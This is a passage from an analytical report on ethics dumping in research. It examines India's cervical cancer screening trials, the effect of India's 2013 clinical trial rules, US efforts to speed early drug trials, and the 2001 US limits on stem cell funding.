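| Lack of due diligence | Failed to fit their conduct to local needs | 6 |
| Culturally inappropriate conduct | Disregarded local customs | 3 |
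| Patronizing conduct | Assumed they knew best | 3 |
| Lack of transparency | Left people unclear about the research | 2 |

The remaining case fitted no category. It was one of the collection's six examples of good practice, and the paper classified the other five by the fault each had avoided. Both cases under "lack of transparency" were examples of good practice, so that category contained no offenses, although the paper illustrated it with a misleading Ebola vaccine trial that it classified under another category.

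Of the seven cases of double standards, only the primate experiments are a clear example of a researcher moving a particular project to avoid a particular law. Another case was a drug trial in India, where the law was stricter than in Europe. Indian law required companies to finish testing whether a drug caused cancer in animals before starting a late-stage trial in patients, while European law let them do both at once.

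The collection cannot show how common ethics dumping is. People put these cases forward because something had gone badly wrong or notably right, and nobody counted the ordinary collaborations. Half the cases came from one workshop in India, so the mix of countries partly reflects where the organizers looked. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of internationally funded trials, with committees in the sponsors' countries judging each plan without knowing where the trial took place.

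### The cervical cancer trials in India

The best-known case in the collection concerns three trials of cervical cancer screening that began between 1998 and 2000. Cervical cancer usually develops slowly from abnormal cells, which doctors can find and remove before they become dangerous. The trials tested three ways to find these cells. In a Pap smear, a laboratory examines cells from the cervix. In visual inspection, a health worker applies diluted acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, which turns abnormal tissue white. The third method is a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes the disease.

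In each trial, the researchers offered screening to women in some randomly chosen areas but not in others, then compared deaths from cervical cancer between the two groups.

| | Mumbai | Osmanabad | Tamil Nadu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | US National Cancer Institute | Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation |
| Screening offered | Four rounds of visual inspection | One round of visual inspection, Pap smear or HPV test | One round of visual inspection |
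| Women not offered screening | 76,178 | 31,488 | 30,958 |
| Deaths among them | 98 | 64 | 92 |
| Women offered screening | 75,360 | 100,258 | 49,311 |
| Deaths among them | 67 | 144 | 83 |
| Reported cut in death rate | 31% | 48% with the HPV test, no significant cut with the others | 35% |

Johari's *Unethical cancer trials in India may have killed 254 women* popularized the total number of deaths in the control groups, and that total is correct. *HPV Test vs Cytologic Testing or Visual Inspection* (Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues, 2009) reported the 64 deaths in Osmanabad. The other two figures come from *US-funded measurements of cervical cancer death rates in India* (2014) by Eric Suba, an American pathologist and the trials' most persistent critic. He took them from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* and a 2013 conference presentation.

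The headline is misleading, however, because 254 is the number of women in the control groups who died of cervical cancer, and screening would not have saved all of them. Another 294 women died of it in the larger groups that were offered screening. Based on the reductions in the last row of the table, offering screening to everyone would have prevented about 90 of the 254 deaths if Osmanabad used the HPV test, or about 60 if it used either of the other two tests.

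Suba's estimate would be much higher. He cites an American expert panel's finding that Pap smears cut cervical cancer rates by 60% to 90% within three years in places with no previous screening. If deaths fell by the same proportion, there would be roughly 150 to 230 fewer, but that would require a far better screening service than the Osmanabad trial achieved. Low attendance was part of the problem in Osmanabad, where 70 of the women who died in the groups offered screening had never been screened, according to *Test group biases and ethical concerns mar New England Journal of Medicine articles* (Austin and Zhao, 2009).

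### The investigators' defense

The investigators argued that the control groups received the care normally available to them. In Osmanabad, only eight of 131,746 eligible women had ever been screened. Health workers taught women in the control villages the signs of cervical cancer and how to seek screening at local hospitals. About 6% went for a Pap smear, and these tests found 41 invasive cancers. The control group was probably slightly better off than it would have been without the trial, but it was worse off than the women in the villages that received screening, and the researchers had created that difference.

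The trial also tested whether a single round of screening would reduce deaths, which experience in rich countries had not shown. Those countries had reduced deaths by screening women repeatedly, whereas a poor district might be able to afford only one round per woman. The investigators argued that governments would not pay for a new program without evidence from a randomized trial that it saved lives. In *Response to article titled “US-funded measurements of cervical cancer death rates”*, Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues (2014) accused Suba of distorting the facts and warned that misinformation could further delay women's access to screening.

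Suba answers that the benefit of screening was already known. Indian researchers had estimated by 1992 that one round would reduce cases of cervical cancer by 25%, the same reduction the Tamil Nadu trial found 15 years later. The World Bank had approved routine visual screening in that state in 2004, without waiting for the result. The Republic (2013), an Arizona newspaper, reported that similar studies in several other developing countries, including Pakistan, Guatemala and South Africa, had not used an unscreened control group.

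The Osmanabad trial could have ranked the three tests without its control group, since women offered the HPV test died of cervical cancer significantly less often than women offered either of the others. It needed the group to find out whether each test was better than no screening, and for two of them the answer was unclear. Suba, who has worked on Pap screening in Vietnam, calls the result for Pap smears absurd and blames a statistical bias. But a health ministry with a small budget would want to know that a single round of Pap smears, delivered by a well-funded team, might save few lives.

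Leaving the control groups unscreened after 2007 is harder to defend, because the Tamil Nadu trial had by then shown that a single visual inspection saved lives. The Osmanabad team reportedly began offering its control group the HPV test only in January 2011, and the women in Mumbai waited longer. The Republic reported that 15 women in the Mumbai control group had died by 2009, according to the data then available, and about six and a half times as many by the end of 2012. Screening in 2007 would have come too late for some of them, but probably not for all.

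International codes do not settle the dispute over control groups. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the "best proven intervention". Marouf and Esplin point out that it does not specify whether this means the best in the world or the best available locally. The 2008 version lets researchers give a control group less than that for sound methodological reasons, provided that this adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. A control group with no cervical cancer screening fails the test if the standard is worldwide, because the disease can be fatal, but can pass if the standard is local. Doctors had the same argument in the 1990s over trials that gave placebos to pregnant women with HIV in poor countries, when rich countries already had a drug to protect their babies.

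### Why the trials took place in India

Srinivasan and two colleagues, who wrote up the case for the book, argued that the United States would not have allowed a control group without screening. An American review board might well have refused one, but the US Office for Human Research Protections, the branch of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, investigated the Mumbai trial and did not find that its design broke the rules. According to Suba, the office decided that the regulations do not prohibit a study that is pointless or whose answer is already known. The office did object to the consent process and the ethics committee's records.

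The trials also did not begin as an American project. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai as the holder of the National Cancer Institute's grant from 1997 to 2015. India had 60,078 deaths from cervical cancer in 2018, nearly a fifth of the world's total, according to *Community-based Mobile Cervical Cancer Screening Program in Rural India*. The research question also required a large population that had hardly ever been screened, which investigators could not have found in the United States. These reasons explain the location well enough, and looser American rules would not have changed it, so the trials are better described as a double standard than as displacement.

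Other trials may have moved for different reasons. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues list lower costs, faster recruitment, a shortage of patients in rich countries and less rigorous ethics committees. They compare sponsors to a child who asks the more lenient parent for permission. They do not measure how much each factor contributes, and a sponsor that both saves money and avoids a demanding committee by moving may not know which mattered more. India's tighter trial rules of 2013 offer a better test, because they changed one of these factors on a known date.

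### How an ethics committee can exist and still protect poorly

Three committees approved the Osmanabad trial, including its unscreened control group. They belonged to organizations involved in the trial: Tata Memorial Centre, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (part of the World Health Organization) and a local cancer hospital. American universities also review their own staff's research, but three approvals give little more protection than one if the committees all have the same interest in the study and all accept local care as the standard.

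The Mumbai trial also had a review committee. In a January 2013 letter to the hospital's director, HHS reported that the committee had no minutes for numerous meetings or did not provide them. The minutes it did provide did not show how members had voted, and at one meeting in April 2007 too few members were present for a valid decision. HHS also found that the hospital had not adequately told the women in the trial about Pap smears or mammography, which they could have sought elsewhere. Without knowing about these alternatives, a woman cannot make an informed choice to join a group that receives no screening.

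In many poorer countries, research ethics committees lack staff and money. Schroeder and colleagues report that chairs of Kenyan committees described foreign researchers who demanded quick approval, refused to provide a full cost breakdown or insisted that local review was unnecessary because a committee at home had already agreed. An understaffed, poorly funded committee may find it hard to refuse a sponsor that brings jobs and equipment, especially when hospitals in other countries would welcome the same trial. Some researchers avoid local committees altogether. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, one team asked for local approval only after carrying out its research.

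Participants may also have little recourse if a study harms them. In August 2014, the government told the Parliament of India (2014) that the cervical cancer research did not count as a clinical trial, so the question of compensation did not arise. The Supreme Court later dismissed a petition challenging the trials' ethics, according to Scroll.in.

### Rules that travel with the researcher or the funder

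One remedy is to make the rules a condition of funding, so that researchers cannot escape them by working abroad. The Common Rule already works this way, which is why an American office could inspect an Indian hospital's committee. After the office intervened, the committee decided that the researchers should offer visual inspection to the women in the control group, but this was some 14 years after the trial began and about a year after Suba complained. The office could not investigate the two trials the Gates Foundation paid for, because they received no HHS money. NIH's genetic engineering guidelines had the same gap.

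The European Commission funded a more recent attempt, the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, which was drafted between 2015 and 2018. The four people who wrote the 28-case study helped draft it. Its 23 short articles cover fairness, respect, care and honesty. The code prohibits double standards and requires researchers who use animals to follow whichever country's welfare rules are stricter. This requirement would have ruled out the primate experiments in Nairobi if the code had bound the researcher.

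In August 2018, the Commission made the code a condition of Horizon 2020 funding. A European and African partnership that pays for trials on diseases of poverty also adopted it that month, and the University of Cape Town followed in April 2019. Schroeder and colleagues wrote that the code had had "stunning success" and that by September 2020 it applied in more than 40 countries. That figure comes from the two funders' records and shows only where the code applied. Schroeder and colleagues do not compare researchers' conduct before and after 2018. An adviser to the Commission predicted that reviewers would become suspicious of any application for work in poorer countries that did not mention the code, but applicants can easily avoid that suspicion by mentioning it.

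The Commission's ethics reviewers could provide better evidence by reporting how many proposals they had changed or refused because of the code. What the refused applicants did next also matters, because they can seek funding from a company or foundation that has not adopted the code. The study may then go ahead in the same village with less supervision.

### Whether imposing rich countries' standards is paternalistic

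If a European funder blocks a trial that an Indian health ministry wants, it may be overruling people who understand the local choices better. Marouf and Esplin report the argument that the best care in the world is not feasible in many poorer countries, and that requiring it could obstruct research that would improve health there. A ministry that cannot afford repeated screening may have good reason to ask whether a single round is better than nothing. If the funder insists on comparing a single round with the best American care, the trial will not answer that question.

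The code addresses this objection in its eighth article, which states that research is "not a mission-driven exercise to impose different ethical values", and that a study should not take place if researchers from rich countries cannot agree with local people on an acceptable way to do it. This allows local people to refuse a study, but it does not help them if they want one that the funder considers unethical.

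The objection is stronger when the people taking the risk have given informed consent. It does little to excuse the Mumbai trial, because a local hospital's approval was no substitute for the women's own informed choice. Local care also depends partly on the prices that drug companies charge, so a company could make a treatment unaffordable and then cite its absence to justify giving a control group nothing.

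Stricter standards sometimes come from poorer countries, and India's rule on animal testing is one example. After their experience with geneticists and other researchers, San leaders in South Africa wrote a research ethics code that cites past offenses such as photographing breastfeeding mothers and bypassing community leaders. A European funder that required its researchers to follow the San code would be enforcing the hosts' standards instead of its own.

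## Where drug trials went when India tightened its rules and US approval was slow

Critics of ethics dumping want poorer countries to have stronger protections for research participants. India introduced some in 2013, and the number of new drug trials there fell sharply. The health ministry was already counting applications and approvals, so the effect of the rules is easier to trace than in most cases of displacement. In the United States, officials worry that slow approval is sending early drug trials to Australia and China. Most places that might receive these trials have their own review systems, so a trial that leaves a slow or strict setting can still face review.

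### The abuses that led to India's rules

India opened its hospitals to global drug trials in 2005. *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* (Sariola, Jeffery and colleagues, 2018) reports that the government hoped for foreign income and scientific skills, and that companies wanted low salaries and a large pool of patients. Consent was often poor. Shirin Abdul Khan, who joined a tuberculosis trial in 2009 at 16, told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Clinical research*) that she and her friends signed a blank form each time they collected their 150 rupees, about $2.50. Some trials gave rural patients consent papers in English, which most of them could not read.

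A vaccine study caused the greatest outcry. In 2009, the American nonprofit PATH began a project that vaccinated 24,777 girls in two Indian states against HPV. Seven of the girls died, and the Indian Council of Medical Research, a partner in the study, suspended it in April 2010. Lok Sabha's *Clinical Trials* (2013), a health minister's answer to the lower house of India's parliament, reports that a government committee thought the deaths were most probably unrelated to the vaccine. But the committee criticized the consent process, the monitoring of side effects, the insurance and the inclusion of girls from vulnerable tribal groups.

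The minister also reported that 668 people had died during drug trials in 2010, and that the trials had caused 22 of the deaths. Many participants had cancer or heart disease, so the gap between the two numbers is not suspicious in itself. But Chandra Gulhati, a medical editor and activist, pointed out that the companies or institutions responsible for trials employ the investigators who report on such deaths, which gives the investigators a reason to blame the participant's illness.

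In February 2012, a health rights group asked India's Supreme Court to act on trials in the state of Madhya Pradesh that had enrolled people without proper consent and failed to compensate the injured. The government began changing the rules in January 2013. That September, the court halted trials of new drugs until the government had a system for monitoring them.

### What the rules required

The first changes set out how sponsors must report serious injuries and pay for them, gave the regulator power to inspect, and required ethics committees to register with the government. Three layers of expert committees then had to approve each trial. From November 2013, researchers had to film every participant giving consent. Other orders limited each investigator to three trials at a time and barred trials at hospitals with fewer than 50 beds. The court also told the regulator to consider whether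 a new drug offered anything that existing treatments did not, and whether India needed it.

Some of these rules closely matched the abuses; a video, for example, would have exposed the blank forms. The compensation rule went much further. According to *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns*, sponsors had to pay if an experimental drug failed to produce the intended benefit, even when the participant had received a placebo. Researchers run trials because they don't know whether a drug works, and they don't expect a placebo to cure anyone. A sponsor that followed its approved plan could therefore owe money to a large share of its participants. According to *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*, India's regulations were by far the most stringent in a comparison with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa.

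### Why the counts of Indian trials disagree

The best series comes from the ministry's answers to parliament. The figures for 2009 and 2015 are in Parliament of India records, and those for 2010 and 2011 are in the 2013 answer. Lok Sabha's *Clinical Trials* (2015) covers 2012 to 2014, and Lok Sabha's *Clinical Trials* (2019) covers 2016 onward.

| Year | Applications | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
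| 2009 | 492 | 488 |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 |
| 2012 | 480 | 253 |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 |
| 2014 | 230 | 198 |
| 2015 | not given | 216 |
| 2016 | not given | 129 |
| 2017 | not given | 213 |
| 2018 | not given | 196 |
| 2019, to June 24 | not given | 111 |

Permissions for drug trials in India fell by 71% between 2012 and 2013, leaving them 86% below their 2010 peak. Other accounts give a peak of 500, which comes from *Number of DCG(I) approved Clinical Trial registered in CTRI website*, a count by the drug regulator, CDSCO, of approved trials that appeared in India's public registry. Its totals for 2011 and 2012 are slightly higher than the ministry's, probably because some sponsors registered a trial the year after they got permission.

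The very low figures for 2013 are misleading. Fierce Biotech's *Indian clinical trials plunge amid increased scrutiny* (2013) compared 12 approvals from part of the year with full-year totals. Root's *Pharmaceutical Start-Ups and Clinical Trials Lagging In India* (2014) reported an industry group's count of 17, down from 55 in 2012. The group must have counted a narrower category, since the ministry granted 253 permissions in 2012. The Hindu later put the 17 in a series with the ministry's counts of 529, 283 and 253, which made the one-year fall look like 93%.

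Sariola and colleagues used lists on the regulator's website and found a smaller drop, with approvals in 2013 at about half their level in the previous two years. In *Clinical Research Environment in India* (2014), Burt, Sharma and colleagues used ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's registry, and found that Indian trials declined by 14.6% a year from 2010 to 2013, or about 38% in total. Part of the difference may be that the American registry includes studies of surgery and behavior, while Indian law at the time used "clinical trial" only for tests of new drugs.

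By 2014, permissions had returned to 78% of their 2012 level, but applications had hardly recovered. The ministry was partly clearing a backlog, since its totals include permissions for applications from earlier years. In the first half of 2019, it granted permissions at a rate of about 230 a year, still less than half the 2010 peak.

Late-stage trials may have recovered better. Sahoo, Meher and colleagues (2026), in *Phase III Trials in India*, analyzed 1,385 phase 3 trials, the large tests that usually come last before a drug is sold. Their percentages imply about 51 registrations a year from 2007 to 2014 and 93 a year from 2015 to mid-2025. Registration became compulsory only in 2009, which exaggerates the increase. But even if all the 2007–2014 registrations had come in 2009 or later, they would have averaged only 68 a year.

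### How much was strictness and how much was uncertainty

About 60% of the fall in permissions between 2010 and 2013 came before the new rules. In 2011, applications dropped by 44%, although the ministry granted nearly as many permissions as it received applications. *Indian Clinical Trials Sector Slowing Down* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that experts at an industry conference were already blaming slow approvals, poorly trained reviewers and an uninterested government. The financial crisis had also made sponsors reconsider work abroad, but it cannot explain most of the decline. CenterWatch's *Slow to negative growth in select emerging markets* reports that industry-sponsored trials in India fell by 22.4% a year between 2010 and 2014. It reports smaller declines of 10.7% in South America and 1.1% in the United States, Western Europe, Canada and Japan.

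In 2012, sponsors returned with 480 applications, but the ministry granted only 253 permissions. Applications then fell by more than half in 2013. At the 2012 approval rate, the ministry would have granted about 109 permissions that year instead of 73. Most of the drop in permissions therefore came from sponsors not applying, although some may have stayed away because they expected a refusal or a long wait.

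Observers disagree about the main reason clinical trials in India declined. *Despite drop in clinical trials, strengthened regulations top priority* (Koul, 2014) reports that the health minister told parliament in February 2014 that stringent regulations had reduced applications. *Across Time*, a review of the history of Indian trials, mainly blames uncertainty, arguing that sponsors held back until the rules were clarified. NIH suspended 40 trials in India in July 2013 because of uncertainty about the new requirements. This supports the uncertainty explanation, since NIH, as a public agency, had less reason than a drug company to exaggerate its difficulties.

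A heart disease trial provides better evidence that the rules hindered research. *The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)* (Joseph, Pais and colleagues, 2018) reports on a trial of a pill that combined four common drugs. The trial already had permission and was recruiting at 22 Indian sites when the rules changed. Five sites closed, and investigators at others said that recruitment had become more expensive and complicated. The number of Indians joining the trial fell by 72%, from 375 in the first half of 2013 to 106 in the first half of 2015. Recruitment in the Philippines, the trial's second-largest source of participants, never fell by more than 32% and recovered faster. The comparison is rough because, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, modest funding and changes in the number of sites also affected recruitment in India. But the decline cannot be due to sponsors waiting to apply,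 because the trial had already been approved.

Indian recruitment recovered after the government relaxed several requirements. Ranjit Roy Chaudhury, who led the government's expert committee reviewing the system, described the changes in a co-written article. A December 2014 amendment ended a sponsor's duty to provide free treatment once an injury proved unrelated to the trial. In July 2015, the government limited the video recording requirement to vulnerable participants in trials of new chemical compounds. It also dropped the limits on investigators' workloads and hospital size, leaving ethics committees to decide what was suitable. Because these changes made the rules both clearer and looser, one cannot tell from the recovery whether clarity or looseness mattered more to sponsors.

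India did not return to its old system, and new rules in 2019 extended regulation to health research that did not involve new drugs (Paramasivan, Davies and colleagues, 2021, *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*). The ministry's count of drug trials showed no clear drop in the first months after that expansion, but it ends too soon to measure any lasting effect.

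### Whether India's trials reappeared elsewhere

Several companies said they had moved trials out of India. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in 2015 that the Indian drug maker Biocon was running a late-stage trial of a copy of the cancer drug trastuzumab in Europe, and that two Indian research contractors had gone to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Mary Francis, who ran a contract research company, thought the center of the business had shifted to China. She said firms in Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia were flourishing because approval was faster and the rules were less strict.

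These accounts show that some displacement occurred, but not how much. Companies that wanted looser rules had an incentive to talk about leaving, and some had other reasons to go. Biocon may have wanted European data to help sell the drug there. Francis also said that Eastern European firms had cut their prices, which reduced India's cost advantage.

International totals cannot show whether the trials India lost moved abroad, because there were too few of them. The ministry granted 180 fewer permissions in 2013 than in 2012. *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2017) counted 11,537 drug trials in 30 leading countries in 2013. If all 180 had gone to those countries, they would have made up only 1.6% of the total. Measuring the share that moved would require following individual trials, such as the 40 that NIH suspended and the 162 that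 the regulator had approved but that were on hold after the court intervened. Public registries list trial sites, so researchers could check which of these trials resumed, ended or opened in another country.

The heart disease trial was mostly delayed rather than moved elsewhere. Although it was running in several countries, recruitment took five years instead of the planned two, and 48% of the participants were Indian. China was not an easy alternative either. Joseph and colleagues spent two years seeking approval there and in Brazil and Argentina, then withdrew their applications.

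A trial that moved from India to Europe probably became no riskier for its participants. A move to a country with more lenient rules could have raised the risk, but the company would still have needed approval there. Patients in India may have lost more from the research that stopped. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières waited two years without getting clearance to study people with both HIV and tuberculosis.

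### The American case for faster approval

American officials now cite the loss of trials as a reason to loosen their own system. On June 22, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched a program to bring early drug research back to the United States. The program's roadmap, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), compares US approval times with those in Australia and China.

An American sponsor must send the FDA an investigational new drug application before testing a new drug on people, and the application takes effect after 30 days. HHS acknowledges that this wait is comparable to those in the other two countries. But IRB approval and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls. In Australia, regulatory approval can take as little as 21 to 28 days.

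Comparing 13 months with 21 days overstates the gap, because 13 months is the upper end of a range that covers both contracts and ethics review, while 21 days is the lower end for a single step. A fairer Australian figure, also in the roadmap, is under 70 days from final protocol to the start of the trial. HHS does not say how much of the 13 months goes to IRBs and how much to contracts, and budget negotiations alone can last several months.

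Much of the American delay occurs before the sponsor applies. On average, 380 days pass between a sponsor's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and the sponsor's application. HHS attributes part of this delay to its own failure to explain what it needs, which leads companies to do months of unnecessary studies. It estimates that clearer requirements, suited to an early trial, could save six to 12 months. India had a similar problem with unclear rules, and HHS could fix its own without weakening ethics review.

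The roadmap is a political document as well as a technical one. It warns of military and economic advantages passing to China, and its stated aim is to protect American leadership, so the department has reason to emphasize delays at home and speed abroad. Members of Congress from both parties have also proposed testing an Australian-style system, according to *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

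HHS reports that China registered more than 7,100 trials in 2024, or 39% of the world total. This is evidence that China's share has grown, but not that American trials moved there. China has a large drug industry and many patients, so many of those trials would have taken place there however quickly American boards worked. The roadmap says that American money increasingly funds research on Chinese patients. To attribute that research to slow review, HHS would need to know which companies had planned to start in the United States and why they changed their minds.

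### How Australia and China review early trials

A company that moves a trial to Australia for speed is still moving to a reviewed setting. Under the country's notification scheme, a human research ethics committee must approve the trial, and the sponsor then notifies the national drug regulator, which does not normally evaluate the data. This removes a stage that American sponsors face, but it makes the committee more important, because government scientists may not have checked whether the animal tests justify the first human dose. If the committee has the right expertise, the relative risk of a trial that moves to Australia should be close to 1.

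The FDA's planned pilot would use only part of this model. Universities, hospital networks and contract research companies would help sponsors prepare and check their applications, and the FDA would keep its power to stop a trial. Contract research companies make their money by running trials for sponsors, so their advice may not be as independent as an ethics committee's should be.

China is harder to judge because it has more than one route into human testing. For some advanced treatments, including cell and gene therapies, it lets researchers start their own trials with more flexibility than companies usually get. HHS concedes that this involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". That admission deserves some weight because HHS presents China's speed as a challenge the United States must meet. A new gene therapy can cause lasting harm, so weaker supervision at this stage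 could raise the relative risk well above 1. The best evidence would be a comparison of serious injury rates in similar Chinese and American trials.

Companies that test a drug abroad must still meet some American standards if they hope to sell it in the United States. The FDA accepts foreign data only from well-controlled trials that follow good clinical practice, an international standard for conducting trials. But the FDA checks this after people have taken the drug, and the check does not affect researchers who never apply to the FDA.

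### What determines where trials take place

Studies that compare countries suggest that strict review is only one influence on where trials are run, and perhaps a minor one. Haeussler and Rake (2017), in *The changing geography of clinical research*, used ClinicalTrials.gov to analyze trials that began between 2002 and 2012. They counted a trial run in ten countries as a tenth of a trial in each. They then looked for factors associated with more trials in countries outside the traditional centers of drug research.

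Countries that published more scientific papers consistently had more trials, and so did more expensive countries, where price levels made a detectable difference. Large phase 3 trials made up a shrinking share of the total in China, South Korea and India, though companies that mainly wanted cheap patients should have sent those trials abroad first. India's rise looks modest by this method. Its count leveled off at about 130 a year after 2006, while South Korea's climbed from fewer than 11 in 2002 to almost 478 in 2012.

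These results weaken the claim that sponsors simply look for the cheapest place with the fewest rules. But Haeussler and Rake measured general price levels, not the cost of running a trial or the time ethics committees took. A country that publishes many papers is also likely to have good hospitals and experienced regulators, so its scientific output may be a proxy for predictable approval.

Jeong and colleagues compared the 30 countries with the most registered trials from 2011 to 2013. Health spending per person and indexes of economic freedom, human capital and intellectual property rights together accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the number of trials. They treated economic freedom as a sign of light bureaucracy, but the index gives little information about how a country reviews medical research. They also had no data on what trials cost. Their explanation that education attracts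 trials is doubtful, because lower numbers were better in the human capital ranking, and countries with higher numbers had more trials once the other factors were taken into account. With only 30 countries, all chosen because they hosted many trials, the results are suggestive at most.

Neither study followed what happened when a country changed its rules, so neither contradicts the Indian evidence. A strong scientific base can explain why South Korea has more trials than India, while a new compensation rule explains why a sponsor avoids India in a particular year. India has also relaxed a rule. It used to require sponsors to run a phase 2 trial, a smaller test in patients, in India before starting a phase 3 trial there. *Did relaxing clinical trial regulation enhance the stock of scientific knowledge* found that after India dropped this requirement, phase 3 trials without an earlier Indian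 phase increased at first, especially those sponsored by Western drug companies.

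## US limits on stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a limit on federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. No committee weighed the risks and benefits of individual projects, whereas India's drug regulator judged each trial separately. The federal government would not pay for work on cells from embryos destroyed after the announcement, but the same work remained legal with other funding. A scientist with a federal grant therefore had choices much like those of a researcher who faces strict review. She could keep to the older cells, drop the project, or look for another funder or a partner abroad. Several teams have since estimated how much the policy reduced American research, and their estimates differ.

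### The cells and the objection to making them

An embryonic stem cell can develop into nearly any tissue in the body. Scientists take these cells from the inside of an embryo about a week old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. If the cells grow well in the laboratory, they divide indefinitely, and their descendants form a cell line that laboratories can share. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Researchers hoped to use them to replace, for example, brain cells lost to Parkinson's disease or the insulin-producing cells that people with diabetes lack.

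Taking the cells destroys the embryo. People who believe that a human embryo has a right to life consider this killing, and they do not think the hope of curing someone else excuses it. Supporters of the research replied that fertility clinics produce more embryos than their patients use, and that the spare ones would never become children. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), Bush wanted to allow research on existing lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made", without using taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of more embryos.

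If destroying an embryo is wrong, it is just as wrong in a company or in Singapore as in a federally funded laboratory, so moving a project does not increase the harm, as it might if the concern were accidents. Bush also wanted to keep taxpayers from paying for the work, which the policy could do even if every project continued on private money.

### What the August 2001 policy did

In 1995, Congress barred federal money for research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson relied on funds from Geron, a biotechnology company. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that in 1999 the health department's top lawyer concluded that the ban did not cover research on cells that others had derived without federal money. NIH published guidelines for such research in August 2000 and invited proposals, but the new Bush administration put them on hold before NIH made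 any grants.

Under Bush's policy, NIH could pay for research on a cell line only if someone had begun to derive it before 9 p.m. on August 9, 2001, when he announced his decision. NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001) lists the other conditions: the embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors must have given informed consent and received no payment. Like NIH's genetic engineering guidelines, these conditions applied only to those who took NIH funding.

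The 2001 policy expanded funding, since NIH had never funded research on human embryonic stem cells. NIH (2001) welcomed the decision because many more researchers could now study them. But scientists who had expected the broader funding planned under President Clinton saw the policy as a restriction. Any estimate of how much the policy held back research depends on what one thinks would have happened without it.

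The approved lines were also less useful than the government had hoped. NIH eventually approved 78, but only 21 were fit for research and scientists actively used only four, as Moon and Cho (2014) report in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them a poor basis for treating patients. Researchers with federal grants who wanted to use newer lines had to keep that work physically and organizationally separate from their federally funded work, which could mean running a second laboratory.

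In March 2009, President Obama ended the rule that limited funding to older lines. NIH still cannot pay anyone to derive new lines, but its grantees can use 503 lines that others have derived. In January 2026, NIH (2026) stopped approving further lines while it considered whether newer methods could replace them. The main candidate is the induced pluripotent stem cell, an adult cell that scientists have returned to an embryo-like state. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR, 2026) asked NIH to lift the pause. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) and other members of Congress urged NIH to make it permanent.

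### How Furman and colleagues estimated the loss

To estimate the policy's effect, Furman and colleagues followed the research that built on a small set of important papers. An NIH report of June 2001 listed the main publications on stem cells, and 16 of these concerned human embryonic cells and appeared in the citation database the economists used. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the papers that cited these 16 and separated those with an American corresponding author from the rest. Comparing the number of American papers before and after 2001 would not have revealed the policy's effect, because the field was new and growing everywhere, and other countries were catching up with the United States across science as a whole.

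They did the same for 51 key papers on RNA interference, a natural process that scientists can use to switch off individual genes. Both fields grew quickly after American breakthroughs in 1998, but no government policy singled out RNA interference. The two fields also use very different techniques, so few scientists who left stem cell research would have switched to RNA interference and distorted the comparison.

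Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose that for every 100 stem cell papers from other countries, American scientists published 100 before 2001 and 60 afterward, while the American figure for RNA interference fell from 100 to 80. The growth of science abroad presumably affected both fields equally, so without the policy the expected figure for stem cells would also have been 80. The policy's estimated effect is therefore 20 fewer American papers for every 100 foreign ones, a quarter of the expected number. This estimate is valid only if the two fields would have changed in the same way without the policy.

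Furman and colleagues estimated that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level after the policy. The gap was 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, it was 21% and no longer statistically significant.

The August policy cannot explain most of the fall in 2001. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so scientists had begun most of that year's papers before Bush's announcement. The economists attribute the early fall to uncertainty about federal funding around the 2000 election. They acknowledge that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research in the following years too. The yearly estimates are also noisy. In 1999, when there was no new policy, American output was 37% below what the comparison predicted, although that gap was only marginally significant.

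The 25 leading American universities recovered much better than other institutions. On average, they produced about 33% fewer papers than expected, compared with 46% fewer at the others, and their output had almost returned to the expected level after 2003. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Few universities could raise that much or pay for duplicate laboratories. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but not afterward, while the number by purely American teams declined more.

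### Vakili and colleagues' finding of no overall loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted papers about the cells themselves and reached a different conclusion. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and compared the authors' countries with those in two unrestricted fields: other stem cell research (64,047 papers over the same years) and RNA interference (13,813 papers from 1998 to 2010).

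The American share was 34% in the restricted field, 29% in other stem cell research and 34% in RNA interference. If the policy had held Americans back, their share should have been smaller in the restricted field. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, although Americans lagged at first. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the American contribution over time, but said the policy might have delayed some work after 2001.

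### Why the two studies disagree

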